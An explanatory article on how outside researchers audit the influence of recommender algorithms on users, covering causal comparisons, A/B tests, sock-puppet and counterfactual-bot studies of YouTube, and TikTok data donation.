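# External audits of how deployed algorithms change user behaviour

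## What an audit of influence has to measure

An external audit of an algorithm is a study of a deployed system by people who do not work for its operator and do not control its code. Academics, journalists and campaigners have audited YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, X (formerly Twitter), Google Search and, more recently, AI assistants such as ChatGPT. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms and found that they focused heavily on a few platforms, the United States and English-language data.

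Much of this work measures what a system shows to whom. An audit of influence has to measure whether people watch, buy or believe something different because of how the system ranks things. Operators can test this on their own users. Outsiders have to use other methods, and before choosing one they need to define exactly what quantity they want to measure.

### A system that learns from its own choices

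A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each person, and in what order, from a collection too large to browse. A search engine does much the same in response to a query. The company may want advertising revenue or loyal users, but it cannot use those goals to choose the next post, because nobody can trace how one post in one feed affects revenue a year later. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, this is why nearly every platform ranks by predicted engagement. Engagement is what a user does with an item, such as clicking, watching, liking or replying, and the system can record it at once. Companies measure engagement differently. YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, and then switched to predicted watch time.

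The steps are easiest to follow on X, because the company has published code for its "For You" feed. As X (2026) describes it, the system first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the platform. A model takes the user's record of past likes, replies and shares and estimates, for every candidate, the probability of 15 different actions, among them liking, replying, lingering on the post, muting its author and reporting it. Each probability gets a weight, negative for the hostile actions, and the sum is the post's score:

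score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Filters remove spam, duplicates and posts the user has already seen, and the posts with the highest scores appear first. The system then adds what the user does next to its record and uses the updated record for the next request.

The weights a ranking algorithm gives to likes and replies can change which post a user sees first. The blogger S. Messing found in documentation from X's 2023 release that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, a figure that Bekavac and Mayer (2026) repeat in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. In an invented example, a user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and no chance of replying to it, but a 2% chance of liking a political jibe and a 1% chance of replying to it. If a like is worth 1, the photo scores 0.10 and the jibe scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29, so the jibe ranks first even though the user is five times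 as likely to like the photo.

In *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, a 2022 report for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues point out that the system learns only from users' reactions to items it selected itself, based on what it had learned before. Someone who clicks on a couple of political clips gets more of them, has more chances to click, and so leaves a more political record. Knott and colleagues worry that this loop could lead people into ever narrower kinds of content that they would not have reached otherwise. A theoretical analysis from Google DeepMind shows that this can happen in a model. Whether it happens to actual people, and how much, is an empirical question.

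The Knight First Amendment Institute estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves reactions to more than half a million videos. A recommender system also predicts one person's reactions partly from those of similar people, so *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) models each recommendation as a function of all users' histories up to that moment. An auditor who follows a single account therefore sees very little of what produced its feed.

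### Offered, seen, done, changed

A video site may line up several hundred suggestions for one user in a day, and this list is the offer. Exposure is the part of the list that the site shows the user, who may never scroll far enough to see the rest. It counts as exposure whether or not the user acts on it. Engagement is what the user then does. The last stage is any change that follows, such as the user looking for more of the same next month without prompting, or coming to think differently about immigration.

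Audits often measure one of these and discuss another, which can lead them to overestimate or underestimate influence. People scroll past most of what a feed shows them, and a video they watch to the end may have no effect on them. A headline that nobody clicks can still leave its readers with a false belief. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an audit of which accounts Twitter's algorithm made visible before the company became X, keeps its claims within its evidence. It presents its findings as a description of what users experienced, not a strict causal assessment of what the algorithm did beyond users' own preferences.

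### The effect is a subtraction

Write Y for the outcome of interest, say the number of partisan videos one person watches in a week. Y(1) is that number under the algorithm an auditor wants to study. Y(0) is the number for the same person in the same week under some other arrangement. The causal effect of the algorithm on that person is

Y(1) − Y(0)

An audit of influence has to compare what a user saw or did under the deployed algorithm with what the same user would have seen or done under a different one. The second, the counterfactual, never happens, so even a complete log of everything the platform served and everything its users did would not contain it.

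Exposure, engagement and effect can differ widely, as in this invented example. Without the recommender, a user would watch 20 partisan videos a week by searching and visiting favourite channels. With it on, the site shows the user 40 and the user watches 25. Exposure is 40, engagement is 25 and the effect is 5, the difference between 25 and 20. One newspaper could correctly report that the site showed the user 40 partisan videos that week, and another that it added five to the number watched. Neither figure measures the user's opinions, which would require a different Y, such as an answer on a survey.

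The 5 also depends on comparing this recommender with no recommender. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the same user would have watched 23 with a chronological feed (one ordered by time of posting), because the partisan channels they follow post several times a day, and 26 with last month's version of the recommender. The effect of the current algorithm is then 5 compared with no recommender, 2 compared with the chronological feed, and −1 compared with last month's version. A lawmaker who is thinking of banning recommenders wants the first figure, and an engineer who has just shipped an update wants the last. "The effect of the algorithm" is undefined unless the comparison is stated. Researchers often use the chronological feed as the comparison because it is simple to describe and some platforms offer one, but it has its own bias towards whoever posts most.

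The comparison should also include dates. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports an attempt to repeat earlier studies of TikTok's feed, which took about nine person-months over five months. The findings depended heavily on the set-up, including small choices about which topics a simulated user liked and how often it acted. When a result changes between two such studies, the cause may be a change in the algorithm, the videos on the platform, or only the method.

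Sharma and colleagues turn all this into a rule: a causal audit has to name the thing it changes, the outcome it watches and the way it scores that outcome. Common audit metrics, such as the diversity or average popularity of recommended items, name no change. They describe associations under the system as it stands. The rule also separates two kinds of experiment that sound alike. An auditor can change the recommendations and watch the user, or change the user's behaviour and watch the recommendations. Both reveal causes, but only the former measures influence on people. (Performative power, a measure of how much a company can change its users' behaviour by altering its algorithm, builds on the same subtraction.)

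### Taste mistaken for influence

Now add a second invented user, who ignores recommendations and watches 2 partisan videos a week. An auditor with viewing records for both people sees 25 against 2 and may credit the recommender with the whole gap of 23. But the heavy user would have watched 20 anyway:

25 − 2 = (25 − 20) + (20 − 2) = 5 + 18

The recommender accounts for 5 of the 23, and taste accounts for the other 18. Statisticians call it confounding when a third factor, here a taste for partisan videos, increases both how much someone uses the recommender and how much they watch. The two then go together even where neither causes the other.

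In feeds, exposure is especially likely to be correlated with existing taste, because the system learns what users want and shows them more of it. An auditor can partly correct for this by comparing people with similar viewing histories. But the recommender helped shape those histories, so matching on them may remove some of its influence along with the differences in taste.

Confounding can also hide an effect. Knott and colleagues discuss a study by Boxell and colleagues (2017), which found that political polarisation in the US between 1996 and 2016 had grown most among people over 65, the group that used social media least. Boxell and colleagues took this as evidence that social media was not a main cause. This is a fair argument, but older people also tend to trust what they see online more than younger people do, so social media might have affected them more even though they used it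 less, and the survey data can't show whether it did.

Randomisation can estimate a feed's average effect on its users. If a coin toss decides which version of the feed each person gets, people with strong and weak appetites for video land in both groups in about equal proportions, and so do people who differ in ways nobody measured. With large groups, the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0), the difference between a person's outcomes under the two versions. This average can hide opposite effects. A feed that adds five videos to one half of its users' week and takes five from the other half would show an average effect of zero.

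### The experiment that companies can run

Large platforms routinely run A/B tests, in which the software divides users at random, gives each group a different version of the recommender and compares what they do. Knott and colleagues explain why these tests are better than any method available to outsiders. The groups can be enormous and need not consist of volunteers. The change happens inside the service, so people use it as usual and don't have to follow instructions. The company also has far better records of their behaviour than an outsider could collect.

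The best-known published case comes from Twitter. When it introduced a machine-learning recommender in 2016, it kept a control group on the old reverse-chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues (2022) later compared more than 11 million accounts in that group, about 1% of all users, with over 46 million that had the recommender. Knott and colleagues see the result as clear evidence that the recommender strongly affects people's consumption of political content. However, Huszár and colleagues logged the tweets that each user saw. Their study therefore identified the effect on exposure very well, but even with some 57 million accounts it could not establish whether anyone had changed their mind.

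A/B tests also have weaknesses. People in different groups talk to one another, which blurs the difference between the groups, though statisticians have ways of reducing this problem. A more serious problem is that both groups read posts by people who have already learned what the ranked feed rewards, much as YouTube's uploaders once learned to make lurid thumbnails. A test on 1% of users therefore can't show what the platform would be like if nobody had the recommender.

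Outsiders could still learn most of what they want to know from such a test, but they rarely get to see one. Companies mainly use A/B tests to find the version that keeps people on the platform, and they choose which results to release. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2023 essay, major platform companies had published only two studies of their own algorithms' effects.

Court cases have since revealed some of the research that companies keep internal. According to Reuters' *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filings, by lawyers for US school districts, allege that Meta then called off further work and said internally that the "existing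 media narrative" had tainted the findings. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The objection has some force, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and report accordingly. The study also compared using Facebook with not using it at all, so it could not have isolated the effect of the ranking algorithm. But outsiders can't assess these flaws without access to the study. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that in another case, a senior Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't release its user research because others would misinterpret and misrepresent it.

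### Auditing from outside

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) introduced the current form of the idea that outsiders should run their own tests. It begins with SABRE, American Airlines' flight-booking system. Airline staff had noticed that users tended to pick the first flight on the screen even when it wasn't the best one, and they arranged the display to favour American's own flights. The airline's president told Congress that American had built the system for this preferential display and the market share it brought. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered the operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

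Sandvig and colleagues based their approach on the audit study, which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination. In one common version, researchers randomly assign names such as Emily or Lakisha to equivalent CVs, send them to employers, and count the replies. Sandvig and colleagues outlined five ways to audit a platform: read its code, survey its users, download its pages in bulk, impersonate users with scripts, or hire people to act as testers. They warned that surveys and bulk downloads provide little evidence about cause because they involve no random assignment.

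They also doubted that reading code would reveal much, since harmful behaviour may arise only when an algorithm meets its data. X's release supports that doubt. Bekavac and Mayer examined the 2025 version of the company's older repository, about 615,000 lines, and found 13 places where code that actually runs depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

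A CV audit, however, studies the employer, and its outcome is the employer's reply. The same method applied to a platform studies the platform. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), a later handbook with the same main title, defines an audit as repeatedly and systematically querying an algorithm and observing its outputs to infer how it works inside (quoted in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, 2025). This definition suits a study of discrimination very well, but it doesn't mention users, and an audit of influence has to study them.

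Current methods differ in how they supply a counterfactual, meaning how the same person would have behaved without the algorithm's influence. One method is legal data access, in which a law obliges a company to hand over records, as Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does for approved researchers. These records can cover far more people than an outsider could recruit, but they include a counterfactual only if the company happened to run an experiment.

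In a user experiment, researchers recruit people and randomly assign them to use a platform in different ways. One team cited by Knott and colleagues asked young adults in East Jerusalem who were new to Twitter to open accounts, and had a randomly chosen group withhold the information that would have primed the recommender. After four months the two groups did not differ overall in radicalisation, although the result varied with the structure of people's social networks. These experiments tend to have small samples, and participants don't always do as the researchers ask.

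A browser panel is a group of people who agree to install software that records their browsing, so that researchers can see both what a site showed them and what they chose. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) noted that researchers had so far shown this kind of recording to work only on desktop computers, which leaves out phones. Panels also suffer from selection bias, the error that arises when the people in a study differ from those outside it. Knott and colleagues remark that the users most open to radicalisation may be the least willing to share their browsing.

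With data donation, users obtain their own records from a company and pass them to researchers. The records can cover past use, and researchers don't have to rely on users' memories. This matters because self-reports of behaviour can be wrong up to half the time when the question invites a flattering answer, according to Sandvig and colleagues. Donors are volunteers too, and the company decides what the file contains.

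A sock puppet is a scripted account or browser that imitates a user and records what the system serves it. The method needs less cooperation from others than any other kind of audit. Sandvig and colleagues expected US computer-crime law to make it unworkable in many cases and preferred hired testers. It became a standard tool anyway, and Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, cite a later ruling in Sandvig v. Barr as allowing research that breaks a platform's terms of service.

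Audits that use simulated users let researchers control what differs between accounts. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) cloned TikTok sock puppets from the same initial run to test different feed controls on accounts with a shared past. Morosini and colleagues hold a simulated user's behaviour fixed and vary only what the platform can see, such as a stated age of 25 or 55, because when profile and behaviour change together, researchers can't tell which one the algorithm responded to. Both designs make an explicit comparison and measure a causal effect on what the system serves. They can't measure an effect on users, because a script has no tastes or opinions for a feed to change.

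## YouTube: sock puppets and the question of radicalisation

Much of the research on whether a recommender can push people towards extreme views concerns YouTube. As *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) recounts, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci proposed in 2018 that the site recommended more and more extreme videos to keep people watching. In 2019 the journalist Kevin Roose traced one user's drift into the alt-right through YouTube. Critics called this the rabbit hole. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, concluded that the recommender could help lead people to problematic content.

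In 2019 YouTube started to cut recommendations of videos that came close to breaking its rules, and it later said that watch time from recommendations of such videos had fallen by half. Three well-known studies, published in 2023 and 2024, tested whether recommendations lead people to more partisan or extreme videos. All three examined the system after that change, so they cannot settle whether Tufekci was right about YouTube in 2018. Their findings also appear to conflict.

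### A hundred thousand scripted viewers

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, sent 100,000 sock puppets to the site. They needed a political score for each video, and they built it from Twitter. They found the people who had tweeted about the video and counted how many prominent left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those people followed:

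slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

The scale runs from −1 to +1. For example, if the people who shared a video followed 10 of the left-wing accounts and 30 of the right-wing ones, its slant is (30 − 10)/40 = +0.5. Haroon and colleagues divided the scale into five bands, from "very left" (below −0.6) to "very right" (+0.6 and above). Scoring each video separately improved on most earlier audits, which gave every video on a channel the same score. But the score depends on who shares a video, so even a politically neutral lecture on tax law can score +1 if only conservatives share it.

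Each puppet belonged to one band and watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos chosen at random from that band. The videos came from politicians, news outlets, pundits and journalists. The puppet then opened the YouTube homepage and recorded the eight recommendations a visitor typically sees without scrolling. Finally, it opened one of the videos it had watched and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row, as YouTube's autoplay does.

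The homepage matched the training fairly closely. The first recommendation was very right 65.5% of the time for puppets trained on very-right videos, and very left 58% of the time for those trained on very-left videos. Across all eight recommendations, these shares fell to 48% and 33.6%. About 16% of the very-left puppets' first recommendations were right or very right, while about 8% of the very-right puppets' were left or very left.

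The chain of up-next videos gives weaker evidence of a rabbit hole. Over 20 steps, the average slant of the very-right videos that very-right puppets watched moved from +0.77 to +0.79, and that of the very-left videos that very-left puppets watched moved from −0.75 to −0.79. But very-right puppets got 37% more very-right videos at the end of the chain than at the start, with no comparable rise on the left.

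Slant can't distinguish a conspiracy channel from a party broadcaster, so Haroon and colleagues also checked the recommendations against lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had categorised. The categories included "Alt-right", "QAnon" and "Conspiracy", but also "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative". The share of recommendations that led to these channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth and then declined. About 36% of the puppets came across at least one. This figure is much higher than 2.5% because small chances add up over many videos. Someone who draws 20 videos, each with a 2% chance of coming from the list, has a one-in-three chance of drawing at least one that does.

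Haroon and colleagues also concluded that the algorithm leans right. Puppets trained on centrist videos got a right or very-right first recommendation 44% of the time and a centrist one only 30% of the time. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion the same year in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023), using 360 bots, each with its own new Google account. The two teams labelled videos differently and worked on very different scales, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

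The audit does not show what a right-wing viewer would have watched without the recommender. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click, and that their puppets always took the next recommendation.

### Bots that replay real people

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tried to supply the missing comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2024). They used the market-research firm Nielsen's logs of desktop browsing by 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022, taking stretches of 120 consecutive YouTube videos from people who had watched at least 140. Far-right news dominated only 1.12% of these stretches, so a random sample would have contained very few. They deliberately chose 93 far-right stretches and added 32 centrist ones.

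For each stretch, four bots logged in to separate Google accounts and watched the first 60 videos in the same order, with watch times in proportion to the real person's, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four. The control bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The second bot instead always took the top video in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the first 30 sidebar videos, and the fourth picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.

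The estimate is a subtraction:

preference = partisanship of the videos the person chose − partisanship of the videos the rule picked

A positive result means that the person's videos were more partisan than those the bot got by leaving the choice to YouTube. The difference was small for centrist users. For far-right users it was positive under all three rules, and it grew with the amount of far-right news in the person's record. In a regression, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so 30 such videos would widen it by roughly one standard deviation. But individual videos vary so much that the regression explained only 3% to 7% of the variation.

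Hosseinmardi and colleagues also studied what happens after someone watches several far-right videos in quick succession. Earlier work had found that such people go on to watch more of them, possibly because the recommender overreacts. But after a burst of two to four such videos, the gap between person and bot generally grew. The person watched more far-right videos than the recommendations alone would have led to, which suggests that the person's tastes had changed.

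In a second experiment, bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right user's record and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist ones, whether the bots had first watched 30 videos or 120. The homepage changed more slowly, still showing a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones, and these stayed longer for bots with the longer history.

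These results have limits. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, the viewing records did not cover phones, and the partisanship scores applied to whole channels. The team did rule out some other explanations. The result held for far-left users, and it held when the bots for the 17 heaviest far-right viewers subscribed to the three channels those people visited most.

The subtraction isolates the effect of letting the recommender choose the videos. Because the bots share a history, any later difference between them must come from that choice, apart from some randomness in YouTube's responses. But the control bot doesn't show what the real person would have watched without a recommender. The person picked those 60 videos on YouTube, with the sidebar and homepage on the screen, and may have taken many of them from there. The study therefore compares two ways of using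 the same system. It doesn't measure what the previous section called Y(0), the person's viewing with no recommendations at all.

### Who reaches extremist channels, and how

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues observed people instead of using scripts in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022, published in *Science Advances* in 2023). The polling firm YouGov surveyed 4,000 Americans, and 1,181 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their visits between July and December 2020, for a median of 133 days. Whenever someone watched a YouTube video, the extension saved a copy of the page. The copy included the recommendations on offer and a subscribe button that showed whether the viewer already followed the channel, neither of which a list of visited addresses would have captured.

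The team used lists by researchers, journalists and campaign groups to assemble 322 "alternative" channels, including Joe Rogan's and Steven Crowder's, and 290 "extremist" ones, such as David Duke's. About 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel. Even within these groups, a few people did most of the watching, with 0.6% of participants accounting for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. That is about seven people in a panel of this size, so the findings on heavy extremist viewing are based on very few cases.

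The surveys helped show who these viewers were. In 2018 most of the participants had answered questions on hostile sexism, for instance whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain of discrimination. Chen and colleagues modelled viewing time from these answers along with age, education and other traits. Predicted time on alternative channels rose from 0.4 minutes a week at the bottom of the sexism scale to 383 minutes at the top. Viewing in 2020 can't have caused answers given in 2018, though earlier viewing could have. Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that YouTube had already radicalised susceptible users before it changed its algorithm.

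People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of all views of alternative videos, and the equivalent figure for extremist videos was 85%. Roughly half of these views immediately followed a visit to a page outside YouTube, such as a search engine or another social network. The study's title emphasises these external links, but mainstream news videos got 42% of their views the same way. More distinctively, 9% of views of extremist videos followed a visit to a fringe network such as Gab or 4chan, despite the small reach of those sites.

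Chen and colleagues also defined "rabbit hole" by four conditions so that they could count cases. The table shows how many cases remained as they added each condition.

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one on screen | 0.07% | 5.4% |
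| The viewer did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The last two conditions treat a subscription as a sign of existing taste, so the definition undercounts rabbit-hole events. If someone follows a recommendation to an extremist channel in July, subscribes, and watches 50 more of its videos by December, only the first view counts, because the other 50 came after the person subscribed. Chen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound.

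There is also selection bias. YouGov had deliberately included 1,000 people with high levels of racial resentment and hostile sexism, but 97 of them (about 10%) installed the extension, compared with 39% of the nationally representative group and 31% of the heavy YouTube users. Survey weights can make up for the small number of resentful participants, but not for any difference between those who agreed to the recording and those who didn't.

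### Why the answers differ

Haroon and colleagues trained their very-right sock puppets only on very-right videos, and 48% of the homepage recommendations the puppets then received were very right. That share suggests a filter bubble when compared with an even political mix, but moderation when compared with the puppets' training, which was 100% very right. Hosseinmardi and colleagues made the second kind of comparison, using a person's own viewing as the baseline, and reported moderation. The two findings are compatible because YouTube recommends partisan videos to partisan users, but fewer than the most partisan users choose for themselves.

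Scripted users also lack the preferences that lead a person to pick one recommendation over another. Chen and colleagues found that when participants were watching an extremist channel, 54% of the recommendations on the page led to alternative or extremist videos, but 74% of the recommendations they followed did. A bot that picked at random would have ended up on such a video 54% of the time. The counterfactual-bot method would correctly attribute the 20-point difference to the viewers' preferences. But all those clicks were on recommendations, and neither study shows what the viewers would have watched if the page had offered no recommendations. *Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) cites a simple simulation by Ribeiro and colleagues to support a similar point, that an audit can reveal little about how common radicalisation is if it ignores how users choose.

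*The cultural ecology of social media* (2026) uses the sock-puppet and counterfactual-bot results to suggest that radicalisation on YouTube stems mainly from preferences people already have. That is the best reading of the evidence for short-run effects after 2019, but it would go too far to conclude that recommendations play no part in forming those preferences. All three studies start with the tastes people have after years on the platform, and the data would look much the same if the recommender had slowly shaped those tastes.

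To learn whether recommendations change opinions, researchers have to vary the recommendations and question the viewers. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) did this with recommendation networks adapted from YouTube's own. Participants started with one video and then repeatedly chose the next from four options, up to a total of five videos. The number of options that shared the political side of the video just watched was three in the slanted version and two in the balanced version. The effects on polarisation were limited. This is the most direct evidence on opinions, but it comes from a single sitting, and the rabbit-hole story is about viewing over months or years.

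### How the set-up changes the result

Anyone who builds a sock puppet has to decide how many videos it should watch, for how long, and whether it should log in. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, tested such decisions by running synchronised bots that differed in only one setting. They compared the popularity, range of channels and topics of the recommendations. Because identical bots also get somewhat different recommendations, the team measured that variation and looked for differences beyond it.

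They found that the latest video a bot watched strongly affected its recommendations. Each bot first watched 32 training videos on subjects such as the flat earth, either all fringe or all popular, and then opened one starting video, also fringe or popular. Changing the starting video shifted the average view count of the recommendations by 1.5 or 2.9 million, depending on the training, whereas changing all 32 training videos shifted it by only 0.8 or 1.8 million. This fits with how quickly far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' study. It also suggests that the further a bot follows a chain of up-next videos, the less its recommendations reflect its training.

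Recommended videos averaged nearly 14 million views at the first step of a chain but 6 million ten steps in, where they also came from a narrower range of channels. Chandio and colleagues hadn't selected their bots' videos by party, so some of the rise in problematic channels along Haroon and colleagues' chain may reflect a general shift towards less popular videos, whatever the viewer's politics.

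Studies disagree on whether audit bots need to be logged in. Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference between bots with Google accounts and bots that merely kept YouTube's cookies, and they recommend cookies as a way to save money. Hosseinmardi and colleagues report that, in their own test runs, logging out changed how closely recommendations matched the watch history. The cookie result comes from four crawls per setting, all with popular videos, and its margin of error allows for a difference of almost a million views either way. The comparison also did not measure political slant, so this evidence is too weak to justify auditing political recommendations without accounts. Reducing watch time seems safer, since bots that watched a tenth of each video got much the same recommendations as bots that watched a quarter, and longer viewing made no significant difference either.

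The best test of how session length and the number of accounts a puppet follows affect an audit's findings comes from a simulation of Twitter. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained a model on the likes and retweets of volunteers who had donated their timelines through a browser add-on. They used the model to rank tweets for 6,363 French accounts and compared the result with a chronological feed. Because they had built the platform, they could work out what an audit with particular settings would have found and compare that with the figure for realistic users.

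An auditor whose puppets follow between 10 and 100 accounts would find a median tweet age of 4.8 hours in the ranked feed and 2.8 hours in the chronological one, a gap of two hours. With realistic numbers of followed accounts, the median age in the chronological feed falls to 47 minutes and the gap grows to about 3.7 hours. The puppets in one earlier Twitter audit followed fewer than 60 accounts each, whereas three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150. Longer sessions narrowed the gap, from about four hours for a puppet that read 10 tweets to 3.4 hours for one that read 50.

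The same simulation shows that the political lean an audit finds can depend on whose feeds the auditor averages. Across all users, the ranked feed amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti split the users by their own politics, the ranking mostly favoured politicians close to the user, though far-left users also saw more of some far-right politicians, who shared their hostility to elites. The simulated users never changed in response to what they saw, so the simulation can't show how such settings would affect an audit of radicalisation.

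### Audits published in 2026

Newer audits focus less on whether American partisans get more extreme videos. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) used bots with no viewing history. In each of more than 12,000 sessions during the 2022 French presidential campaign, a bot opened a random video from YouTube's "National News" section and let autoplay choose the next four. Among political figures, the far left and far right were disproportionately visible, and press and radio outlets lost visibility to people who make videos mainly for YouTube.

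The bots had no viewing history, so personal taste can't explain this pattern. Other users' tastes still might, because a candidate who uploads more videos or draws bigger audiences will rank highly under almost any engagement-based rule. Figeac and colleagues say they document what the system offers a new user and don't estimate what it changes compared with some alternative.

Google, which owns YouTube, also knows a lot about what people do elsewhere online, because many news sites carry its trackers. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) examines whether reading news on other sites changes YouTube's homepage. Its sock puppets watch one sports video, visit news articles and then return to YouTube, either in Chrome, which allows the tracking by default, or in Brave, which blocks it.

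Chouaki and colleagues have so far published one result, from 100 puppets. In Chrome, the recommended videos became slightly more similar to false claims catalogued by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, by 0.0134 on a similarity measure whose maximum is 1. They found no such increase in Brave. The contrast between browsers is good evidence that tracking has some effect, but the measure is a weak guide to misinformation because it compares the wording of a video's title and transcript with the wording of a claim, and a video that debunks the claim will use many of the same words. The researchers have not yet measured political slant or tested logged-in puppets.

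In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) investigated a fear among parents in Kyrgyzstan that YouTube was teaching their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. The team searched with equal numbers of Russian and Kyrgyz terms, had sock puppets browse as children might, and asked research assistants in Bishkek to label the languages in 10,741 videos. Language is far easier to label than ideology, so the audit avoids many of the scoring problems in the American studies.

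Most of the recommendations were not in Kyrgyz. A puppet that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a new user. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that YouTube simply gives people more of what they like. The recommendations may have been based on the interest in cartoons and not on the language, since the tilt towards Russian was strongest for children's search terms. The results were similar in Bishkek and in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. The audit measures exposure, and the claim that children then copy the language comes from parents and earlier fieldwork. The team also found remedies that families can use without YouTube's help, such as sharing a device between generations instead of giving a child a separate phone.

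Auditors have also begun to replace the fixed script with a language model. Morosini and colleagues tried this on X, with 1,120 accounts over 24 days around the 2024 US election. They wrote 14 personas based on census data and a Pew Research Center typology of American voters, and gave each to OpenAI's GPT-4o. For every post in the feed, the model read the text and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Such a puppet can reject recommendations, unlike a bot that always takes the top one. X's ranked feed showed these accounts more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed did.

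The same approach takes a lot of computing power and labour when applied to video. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, needed constant human supervision and machines powerful enough to analyse videos as they played. These demands limited the study to four topics, one location and ten days of main data collection. Each simulated teenager also had only one interest, whereas real teenagers have several.

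A persona that turns down posts still has to do so as a person would. Morosini and colleagues argue that the model's quirks cancel out when they compare accounts with the same persona but different stated ages, because both accounts share the quirks. That works for the effect of age, but less well for the finding about toxic posts, because the ranked feed adapts to what an account likes. If GPT-4o, playing a committed conservative, likes angrier posts than actual conservatives do, X will have adapted the feed to unrealistic behaviour.

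## TikTok: viewing histories donated by users

Researchers can use data donation, asking people for records of how they responded to a feed rather than guessing how they would respond. TikTok keeps such records for every account, and EU data protection law requires it to give users a copy on request.

TikTok suits this method well because a user's viewing history is a nearly complete list of the videos the app showed them. Its main feed, the For You page, plays one short video at a time, and the history includes even the videos that the user swiped away after a second. A YouTube history lists only the videos that a person picked from many suggestions.

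### From request to upload

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, normally within a month. The company must also say why it collects the data, how long it keeps them and who else receives them. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2025) examined how TikTok, Instagram and YouTube comply with the GDPR, and found that none of them included this information in the files they supplied. Article 20 entitles people to move their data from one service to another. Neither article gives researchers any rights, so a study depends on users' consent. TikTok also gives files to users outside the EU, including in the US and Brazil, and researchers can use the same method with other services that keep personal records, such as ChatGPT.

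For *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues built a website to collect these files. A participant requests the data in the TikTok app's settings, waits a few days, downloads the file and opens it on the website. Before anything leaves the participant's device, the software deletes private messages, contact details, IP addresses and purchases. After agreeing to a consent form, the participant chooses which of the remaining fields to donate and uploads them.

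Donors had to share only their viewing history, for which they received $5. Sharing other fields, such as likes and searches, could bring the total to $16. The website warned people that some fields might identify them, for instance if they had searched for videos of a relative's small sports team. A survey, for another $4, asked about age, location and opinions of TikTok's recommendations. Researchers can link the answers to the donor's file.

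The viewing history gives a link to each video and the time the person started watching it. Separate lists cover likes, shares, searches, comments and followed accounts. The viewing history doesn't include the video's title, its creator or how long the person watched, and it doesn't mark advertisements or show whether a video came from the For You page, a search or the feed of followed accounts. The list of comments doesn't identify the videos they were posted on.

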